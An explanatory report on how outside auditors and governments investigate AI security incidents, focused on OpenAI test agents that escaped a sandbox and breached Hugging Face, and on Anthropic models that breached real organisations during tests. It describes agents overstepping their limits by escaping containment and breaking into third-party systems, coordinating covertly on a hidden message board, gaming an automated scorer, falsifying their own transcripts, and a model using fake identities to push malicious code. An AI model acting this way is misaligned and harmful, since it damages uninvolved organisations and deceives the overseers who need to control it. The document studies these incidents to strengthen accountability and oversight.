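# Third-party auditors and government fact-finding after AI security incidents

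## What fact-finding after an AI security incident involves

An AI security incident is an event in which an AI system, or an attack on one, causes or nearly causes unauthorised access to computers, loss of containment or theft. A fact-finding investigation tries to establish what happened and why. The company that trained the model usually holds most of the evidence. For the most capable general-purpose models, that company is one of a small number of frontier developers, and a government investigating an incident needs a way to see the evidence it holds.

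In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into software. It ran them with certain safeguards switched off, on machines it had tried to seal off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the models got out from 8 July onwards through a previously unknown flaw in supporting software, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose AI was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking about its own data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the activity on their own network. They found evidence tying it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the next day OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

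A model is a trained program, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, usually text, into an output. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, and set to work on a task, taking one action after another and reacting to the results. Many agents can run on one model at once, and OpenAI's July tests launched tens of thousands. A test sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an agent can run commands without affecting anything outside it. OpenAI deliberately left an opening in its sandboxes by letting agents install software packages through Artifactory, an internal server with outside access.

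A transcript records one agent's run, including its actions and sometimes the reasoning the model wrote out along the way, which researchers call its chain of thought. Transcripts are the closest equivalent to witness statements in these cases and need similar care. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated from the July incident.

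### Why outsiders could not reconstruct the July incident

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 attacker events, which the company used to rebuild the timeline and identify the credentials the intruder had touched. The company still could not tell which model was driving the attack. It considered a commercially hosted model that someone had tricked out of its restrictions, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Neither was right, because the attack came from a developer's own test that had gone wrong.

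The two companies found the link only when they compared their findings. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and said its own inquiry had found the name of an OpenAI server.

Even with the developer identified, outsiders could not get the rest of the explanation. The system that did most of the work was a nonpublic model, meaning one its developer has not released, so no outside researcher could run it to see whether it would behave the same way again. The transcripts were on OpenAI's systems. Some of the most important facts concerned what employees had noticed and what they did about it. An investigator would have to interview people and read the on-call records to learn these facts, because they would not be in the transcripts or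 a log of the attack on Hugging Face. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board, leaving notes there for other agents, and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June on-call staff traced suspicious network activity to the same cybersecurity test and advised that nobody needed to stop the run. By OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not grasp that the message board existed or why it mattered.

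For five weeks, the public had only the information OpenAI chose to release. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before, saying the company was still investigating. OpenAI's account also changed. On 21 July it described the second model as "pre-release", but a week later it called the model an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. At first, OpenAI said the attack was an attempt to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues, who had seen the transcripts, concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. This matters for preventing a repeat, because locking away an answer key would not remove that reason for attacking.

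*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists the questions that outsiders could not answer in July: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how long detection took, and whether anything similar had happened before. OpenAI's August report answered many of these, including the awkward one about earlier signs, but it did not include the prompt, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's voluntary disclosure was fairly generous, but the company chose its timing and scope.

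### How fact-finding differs from response, testing, audit and enforcement

Several kinds of work use the same records and sometimes the same people, but one does not necessarily substitute for another.

Incident responders want to stop the damage and restore service. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They wanted to know whether any foothold remained. Speed matters more to responders than explanation, and a repair can destroy evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that rebuilding Artifactory after the early July outage wiped the agents' message board. OpenAI had kept a copy of the old server's storage. Without that copy, a later investigator would have lost much of the record of how the agents first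 learned to cooperate.

Pre-release testing assesses what a model can do and which safeguards it needs before customers get it. The July test, a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, measures this kind of capability. A fact-finder would ask how the test came to harm an uninvolved party, rather than how well the model scored. A government check that applied only before release would also have missed the model that drove the attack, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. For this reason, Arnold and Llerena argue that transparency laws should focus more on nonpublic models.

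A routine audit compares a company's practices or claims with a standard, usually on a schedule. An audit of OpenAI might check whether its containment rules were adequate on paper and whether staff followed them. The evidence can be thin. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on a risk report that Anthropic, another frontier developer, had written about itself. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight and disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Relying on a company's own report may be a reasonable way to check an argument, but it would be a poor way to find out what happened on a particular night in July, because the report can contain only what the company already knows and has decided to include.

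Enforcement is about liability. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies, and a prosecutor or civil claimant would ask whether a person or company broke a law or a duty, and what penalty or compensation follows. Those questions are limited to the elements of a given offence or claim, so they leave out much of what explains the July incident. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Setting an agent an exercise that may have no solution is hardly a crime, but it seems to be one of the main reasons the agents went looking elsewhere. A fact-finder has to be free to investigate such causes. Enforcement and fact-finding can also interfere with each other, since employees who fear prosecution have good reason to say little to anyone.

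### The parties

The developer holds half of the technical record because it trained the model and, in the July case, also designed and ran the test. The victim holds the other half and has its own interest in publishing it. Forlini found Hugging Face's account of the attack, published in late July, noticeably more technical than OpenAI's. Suppliers also matter, because OpenAI could reproduce the flaws and test the repairs only with help from JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

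A third-party auditor is an organisation outside both the developer and the government that examines the developer's models, records or practices. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, took this role in July at OpenAI's invitation. The security firm CrowdStrike also checked OpenAI's findings, but OpenAI described it as one of the experts assisting the company's outside lawyers. A claim that "external advisors" have validated an account could refer to either arrangement.

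The government agencies with the most relevant expertise are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the EU AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. An agency can demand records only if a legislature has given it that power, and legislatures also decide what companies must report. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois covered the July incident at all. They argue that agencies need investigative powers because nobody can list in advance every detail that will matter in a serious event.

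MeriTalk reported that a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and The Alliance for Secure AI asked the White House, in a 30 July letter, to investigate the breach together with independent auditors. The signatories wanted to know how the breach occurred, whether existing safeguards and reporting mechanisms were adequate, and how to prevent another.

### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured environment at its testing partner, Irregular, left the connection open, so the models reached the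 internet without defeating a sandbox. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of writing had not noticed the intrusions.

That first search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found only in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar or worse severity. METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents is separate from its November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted.

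| When | Developer and event | Who disclosed it | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic: an early Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real third-party system during a test | Anthropic, 9 September | Anthropic; METR review |
| April to July | Anthropic: three Claude models breached three organisations during tests | Anthropic, 30 July | Anthropic with Irregular; Irregular separately; METR review |
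| May | OpenAI: agents in a training run used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI, August | OpenAI |
| 26 June to 5 July | OpenAI: agents took control of an internal package server | OpenAI, August | OpenAI; METR and Redwood briefly |
| 8 to 20 July | OpenAI: agents broke into Hugging Face and then further into OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | Both companies; CrowdStrike; METR and Redwood for part of the period |
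| 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software developer during a UK AISI test | UK AISI | UK AISI and Anthropic |

In the last case, unusually, a government body, UK AISI, was running the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) described how the model used false identities to press a real developer into approving harmful code. UK AISI would normally be a possible investigator, but here an investigator would need to examine UK AISI's own precautions. A government setting up an inquiry should plan for that conflict.

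According to XenoSpectrum, UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have been able to tell that they were being tested. Only the first explanation would be reassuring, and a record of what the agents did may not be enough to choose between them. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar behaviour and, in the most thorough inquiries, to see experiments that remove parts of the data and measure what changes. Establishing a cause can therefore require much deeper access than establishing a sequence of events.

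### From report to follow-up

A government that takes on such an investigation faces roughly the following tasks, though several of them overlap in time.

1. It has to learn that something happened. Hugging Face noticed its own breach and said so publicly. In the Anthropic cases the developer was the only party in a position to tell anyone.
2. It decides whether the event deserves an investigation, and asks the companies involved to preserve their records before repairs erase them. In July the useful moment for that request had partly passed before anyone outside OpenAI knew there was a case.
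3. It chooses an investigator and makes sure that the investigator has the legal powers the work requires.
4. It settles the terms of reference, the written agreement or order that fixes the questions, the dates, the access and the right to publish. OpenAI set the dates for the METR and Redwood work, which left the May training incidents outside it.
5. It obtains access to the model, the transcripts and the staff. Where the investigator cannot check something directly, the inquiry has to rely on an attestation, a formal statement by the developer that the thing is true.
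6. It finds people who can interpret the material and the computing power to search it. Nobody can read 481 million transcripts, so the investigator will depend on AI tools for much of the reading and has to test how much those tools miss.
7. It protects the investigator's independence from the company while the work goes on, including in arguments over redactions, the passages that a developer wants removed before publication.
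8. It publishes what it can, passes the rest to those who can act on it, and later goes back to see whether the developer made the changes it promised. OpenAI's August report contains a long plan of action. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to assess that plan, so checking it remains a job for someone else.

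## How outside investigators examined the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

The METR and Redwood Research inquiry at OpenAI is probably the best-documented outside investigation of an AI security incident so far. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted it with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. Their 91-page report, published on 26 August 2026, describes their method and several of their mistakes in enough detail for other investigators to learn from both.

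### The agreement with OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and began work that evening. The agreement had seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and did OpenAI use them internally or only in tests?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order did they happen?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
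5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate agents collaborate to a significant degree, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test, ExploitGym, contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym. The others resemble questions in a post that METR had published the day before, on how to investigate an AI system's tendencies after an incident. METR's post also covered three topics that the agreement left out: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern of incidents, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The parties also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the security compromise, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for remediation. The inquiry therefore covered the conduct of the agents but not that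 of the company, including how its staff handled the warning signs of May and June.

OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal package server, on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The transcripts and Hugging Face's account of when it shut the intruders out both support the end date. The investigators did not check the start date because that was also out of scope. The period excluded the May training incidents and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

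The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, the day OpenAI switched to a new Artifactory server. For the rest of the earlier period, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps.

OpenAI handed over copies of data and considered requests for more, but the investigators could not search its systems themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI called its "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had done in July but could not test what the same agents would have done under other conditions, such as when given a solvable task.

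### Three visits

The plan was for a single two-day visit ending on the evening of 31 July. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. They asked for broader data to form their own view, and OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and a set of roughly 1.2 million board entries. The full set of entries arrived late on the last day. In their 1 August draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know enough about how OpenAI had compiled the data or what was missing from it.

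Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After reassembling the fragments, the team counted about 63,000 ordinary messages and 6,000 files on the board. The entries they could not classify probably contained a few thousand more items.

On 3 August the team sent OpenAI a list of the datasets they needed to tell whether they had seen all the relevant activity. They offered to proceed without those datasets if they could describe the gap clearly in the published report. OpenAI chose that option, saying that the full data would take substantial extra time to reconstruct. It also invited the team back to resolve questions about the data they already had.

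The team spent much of the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, making that data usable. They decoded files, estimated when each action had taken place, and began matching messages to the agents that had written and read them. By the end of the visit, they better understood the kinds of message on the board and how agents had reasoned about ethical limits, but they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination had been.

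The team also learned on this visit that OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as references to Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a sensible way to find attackers, but the resulting collection can't be used to answer some questions, such as what share of agents joined the attack, because agents that didn't join would be mostly missing from it. A test described in the next part suggested that the collection held only a minority of the attack-related activity. The team reported this to OpenAI on 7 August. OpenAI repeated the test, got a similar result and invited the team back once more.

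For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts. These were all the transcripts from ExploitGym runs of the two models involved, from 7 to 13 July, that contained the address of the main message board. Together with the earlier material, and allowing for overlap, the team then had about 1,300 transcripts.

With the larger set, the team could follow a message from its author to its readers, and so reconstruct how the agents' big joint projects had developed. They found that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They also realised that a recurring term on the board, which they had taken for the name of a phase in one of the joint projects, was an agent's name. It usually referred to one of the central organisers, an agent that had sent hundreds of work assignments to others. If the inquiry had ended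 on 31 July as planned, or even after the second visit, the investigators would have published without knowing about the falsified transcripts or correcting this mistake.

The team submitted a revised report on 19 August. It came out a week later alongside OpenAI's own account, after two rounds of comments and redactions from OpenAI.

### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

Investigators who get their records from the company under investigation need to check whether any are missing. Wijk and colleagues could do this using the message board, which recorded the same events and did not depend on how OpenAI had selected the transcripts. They could draw messages from the board at random and check whether the agent that wrote each one appeared in the transcripts they held. If the transcripts were complete, all of those agents should appear in them.

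During the second visit, the team sampled 100 messages, excluding files, and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only 3 of those 15 (20%) to a transcript they had. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 7% to 45% by the Wilson method, which suits small samples. The test therefore gave a poor estimate of how much the team had, but good evidence that they had less than half.

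Besides chance, a weak search is a second source of error, because it makes a collection of transcripts look less complete than it is. A message can go untraced because its author's transcript is missing or because the search overlooked it. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found 6 of the 15 messages, twice as many as the investigators had.

OpenAI then ran a larger version. It sampled 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and traced 25% of those. The uncertainty interval for a sample of that size is roughly 20% to 30%, and the true share was probably a little higher than 25% because OpenAI's search also missed some matches. The replication confirmed that the data OpenAI had supplied was inadequate, and the company responded by supplying more.

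On the third visit, the team repeated the test on the enlarged collection, using a new sample of 100 messages on any subject from 7 to 13 July. An AI agent searched exhaustively for the action that produced each message, trying other methods when the first attempt failed. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six others, it found an agent that had probably written the message or a script that had posted it, but not the action itself, mostly because the transcript ended early or was missing a stretch of activity. It found no author for the remaining message.

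| Test | Sample | Traced | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators, about 285 transcripts | 15 attack-related messages | 3 (20%) | Share of attack-related messages whose writing the team could find in the transcripts held |
| OpenAI's recheck of the same messages | 15 attack-related messages | 6 (40%) | The same share, after a more careful search |
| OpenAI's replication | About 300 attack-related messages | 25% | The same share, with much less chance error |
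| Final test, by author | 100 messages of any kind | 99 | Share of board messages that came from agents whose transcripts the team held |
| Final test, by action | The same 100 messages | 93 | Share of board messages whose writing the transcripts actually record |

The investigators concluded from the final test that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The figures differ because the team could have an agent's transcript but still lack part of what that agent did. As a separate check, the team estimated that 3% to 4% of activity had disappeared when agents' computing environments reset, which is consistent with these figures. Both results are subject to sampling error. A result of 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true figure as low as about 95%, and 93 out of 100 with anything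 from about 86% to 97%.

These percentages are all shares of the traffic on one message board. Agents also communicated in other places, including elsewhere on Artifactory and through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that passed through Artifactory. The investigators thought this estimate was consistent with what they had seen but did not check it carefully. Both the search that built the larger collection and the test that checked it could have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board.

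Other investigators may not have a second record like this, because an agent working alone leaves no messages to other agents. For an equivalent check, they would need another list of what ran and when, such as the victim's access logs or the developer's record of launched jobs, and they would have to ask for it early.

### Using AI to read the evidence

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so three people could not read even a small part of the collection in six days. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. OpenAI's filters for hacking-related material initially interfered with the work, and the team could do it properly only after OpenAI gave them access without those filters.

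The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full collection of transcripts. For each sweep they described a behaviour, such as trying to deceive a human or delete messages. GPT-5.6 Sol then went through every part of every transcript and listed the entries that seemed to match, with an explanation and an importance score from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-scoring entries and a random selection, checked the surrounding transcript where necessary, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read passages that these write-ups pointed to, and some chosen at random.

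The method worked best where the team could check its output against known answers. The transcripts did not record when individual actions happened, so an analysis agent built a way to estimate the times from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. The investigators' hour-by-hour chronology relies on these estimates. The team tested them by hiding known times and predicting them from nearby ones. Across about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours, in a stretch with few clock readings. OpenAI also supplied 20 exact times as an outside check.

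Most of the analysis could not be checked against known answers in this way. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not realise for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a harmful code change an innocuous description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the other agents on the board had approved it.

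GPT-5.6 Sol was the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues had no specific evidence that it lied in its analysis, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Using another developer's model would have removed that conflict of interest, though it would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

AI analysis also shifted the bottleneck from analyzing the material to reading the results. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow and often without the most important findings near the top. The investigators did not have time to read much of the output from the sweeps on large joint projects, team structures and evasion of security checks. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. But they also thought the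 investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, which is hard to dispute given the volume of material.

### Falsified entries, gaps and attestations

Agents had partly falsified 96 of the transcripts, or roughly 7%. This count is a minimum because the sweep that found them missed some cases the team already knew about, including one involving the agent that had started the main message board.

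All the falsification that Wijk and colleagues found was small-scale and obvious once someone looked. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to mislead an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts, and the team saw no case of agents aiming to mislead people. A sufficiently skilful falsification might leave no trace, but the team thought this unlikely because they would then have expected to find some attempts of middling quality, between the crude tests and a perfect deception, and they found none. That argument is reasonable, but a comparison with logs that the agents could not reach would be stronger evidence. The agents' reasoning offered a partial check, since a sweep found no sign that they had tried to manipulate that reasoning to fool the scorer.

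The message board had a similar weakness. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, agents had obtained administrator access to the systems that hosted it and could have altered or deleted old messages. The investigators saw failed attempts to delete messages and no successful ones, but they had no transcripts from those last days because the compromise of OpenAI's systems was outside the agreed dates. This exclusion also limited how well they could vouch for the evidence that was in scope.

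At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including all eleven that GPT-5.6 Sol had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators think some outside process ended these runs, but they do not know what it was. So they cannot say how much of the attack's decline came from agents abandoning it on their own and how much from the sudden loss of its organisers. Records of how OpenAI scheduled and stopped its test runs might settle the question, and would help show how much control the company had over its own test.

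The team had only OpenAI's attestation for several other points. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts it handed over, that the server change on 6 July had erased all earlier messages on the agents' previous board, and that the one early transcript left out no critical step. It also stated that HPIM was a research model it had never intended for production. The investigators noticed nothing that contradicted these statements but could not fully verify them. They labeled them in the text as OpenAI's claims, so readers can see which conclusions would be affected if one turned out to be wrong.

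### How well the evidence supports the findings

The main findings were that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The evidence for the 1,200 figure is very good. OpenAI's search for transcripts containing the board's address returned 1,196, which is close to a direct count, and the board's contents independently show heavy traffic. The evidence for the 700 figure is weaker. It comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts, and it includes both agents that broke in and agents that did something clearly meant to help the attack, such as looking for exposed credentials. Some joined only briefly. A human reader might well get a different number, but a true figure of a few dozen would be surprising. Of 533 agents that had been on the board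 for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% joined in.

The order of events is also well supported, since the reconstructed times held up under testing and the end of the attack matches Hugging Face's own timeline. A good deal of explicit reasoning supports the conclusion that agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, but this conclusion is somewhat less secure because a model with a charitable bias chose many of the passages the investigators read.

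The investigators were more tentative about how capable the agents were as a group. They believed that the agents had together reached milestones that no single agent was likely to reach alone, but they had not run the comparison needed to show this. Their answer to the question about ExploitGym was that impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat, which is plausible but also untested. They cited an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, but without HPIM nobody could check whether agents given only solvable tasks would have behaved better.

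The search for agents trying to warn a human found three to six that briefly considered it and none that did. It may have missed some, but even if it missed several times as many as it found, warnings would still have been very rare among 1,200 agents.

### The criticism that OpenAI set the terms

OpenAI chose the dates, could reject any question, supplied all the data and could redact almost any non-public information. These conditions raise the question of how independent the result can be.

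The exclusions significantly limited the investigation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Reuters reported in early September that rogue OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites, which OpenAI had not previously disclosed. Those agents may have had nothing to do with the July test. But the investigators had no mandate to check, because the agreement with METR and Redwood excluded whether there was a wider pattern and whether the July agents had used the same board to attack anyone else. The choice of causes to examine was also lopsided. OpenAI added a question about whether the benchmark had contributed, while the role of its own training stayed out of scope.

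OpenAI gave reasons for several of its decisions. It tied the dates to specific events and said that the broader data would take too long to reconstruct. It cited intellectual property when it limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning. The version the team had submitted privately contained more than a hundred. OpenAI gave the same reason for removing some context about how it had trained and used HPIM. It also invited the investigators back twice and gave them the data that exposed the weaknesses in its first selection. OpenAI probably would not have done that if it had been intent on controlling the result, although it could have refused at each step.

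The investigators responded mainly through disclosure, listing the excluded topics and stating who had set the dates. Wijk and colleagues said on the first page that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they had marked. They stood by their substantive claims but acknowledged that not wanting to deter other developers from inviting outsiders had affected some judgement calls in the drafting. They also said that they had not seen OpenAI's own account before publication and that confirming it was not part of their task.

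The criticism applies more to some uses of the report than to its contents. The investigators' account of what the agents did between 8 and 13 July is credible, and they were candid about its gaps. But the report does not support claims that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, that its managers acted reasonably, or that its repairs will work, because no outsider in this inquiry examined these questions.

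### METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents

On 31 August, five days after METR and Redwood published, Anthropic said it was planning an independent review with METR. Anthropic already had its own explanation. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed its incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour, one of them motivated reasoning. By 9 September the two organisations had signed an agreement covering the four intrusions Anthropic had found in its own tests.

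The terms Anthropic announced are broader than OpenAI's in several ways. METR can see transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred, so it can at least look for a pattern. Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with METR. The initial term is eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
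| Time agreed | Two days on site, later extended to six | Eight weeks, extendable |
| Events covered | The attack on Hugging Face and its precursors, 26 June to 13 July | Four incidents between January and July |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from 7 to 13 July | Access extends beyond the periods of the incidents |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed in depth | Employees may share confidential information |
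| Published result | Report of 26 August | Apparently none by early November |

The announced access covers Anthropic's transcripts and staff. The misconfigured test environment was at Irregular, the evaluation partner, so investigators would also need access to Irregular's records and staff to find out why the internet connection was open.

METR's involvement led to the discovery of the fourth incident before METR had reported anything. Anthropic said its first search, which missed that incident, had relied on AI agents because of the volume of material and the company's wish to disclose quickly. The wider search covered 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed.

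Anthropic noted that the wider search found the four known incidents again, but a search that misses one in five such incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Planting a larger number of realistic test cases among the transcripts would measure the miss rate better. An outside investigator could also draw a random sample from the 98% of transcripts that the first stage discarded. The search relied on Claude to read transcripts of Claude, which raises the same difficulty as GPT-5.6 Sol's role in the OpenAI inquiry.

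METR does not appear to have published findings on these incidents by early November 2026, although eight weeks from the announcement would have ended on 4 November. The two sides may have extended the term or started it later. METR's separate November study of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks and, as The Indian Express reported, drew on interviews with employees and information about several unreleased models. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, by contrast, relied only on that document, and Jurkovic and colleagues said they expected different terms in future. METR's access to Anthropic varied so much within a few months that a statement that METR has examined the company is of little use unless readers know which piece of work it refers to.

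Claude Mythos 5's behaviour during UK AISI's test appears to have had no comparable outside examination. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the institute's 43 test runs. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice in such tests at the time but no longer is. People could study nine transcripts individually, which would avoid much of the dependence on AI readers that was a problem in the OpenAI inquiry. Anthropic's statement of 31 August mentioned the planned METR review just after describing this case, but its 9 September post on the agreement with METR left the case for a separate assessment. Anthropic, which built the model, published that assessment on 23 October alongside a report from UK AISI, which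 ran the test. Anthropic called the UK AISI report independent.

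## Receiving incident reports and deciding which to investigate

METR could examine the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents because both companies disclosed them and invited outsiders in. A government that doesn't want to depend on invitations has to hear about incidents directly. By late 2026, three US states and the European Union had passed laws that require developers to report some incidents.

### Who must report, to whom and by when

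The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, set the pattern for the state laws. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same threshold and the same definition of a critical safety incident, but give developers much less time to report one. A law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes the 72-hour deadline as one of New York's marked departures from California's law.

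In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Required contents | In force |
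|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovering the incident | Date; why it qualifies; a short, plain statement; whether it involved internal use of a model | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe it | The same four items | 1 January 2027 |
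| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | Date, reasons and statement; the reporting form also asks about internal use | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Code: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Code: events, harm, model involved, response and causes; updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Duty from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

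In all three states, a developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

California's was the only state law in force at the time of the Hugging Face attack. New York's will apply only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in that state. In New York and Illinois, every frontier developer must report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for failing to do so, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

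The state reports are very short. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee described SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach", and a developer could meet its reporting requirements with a few sentences. A final report under the EU Code would be much closer to what a fact-finder needs.

### Testing the Hugging Face incident against the definition

The definition that the three states share has four categories:

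- **Model weights:** unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or changing or stealing them, where this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

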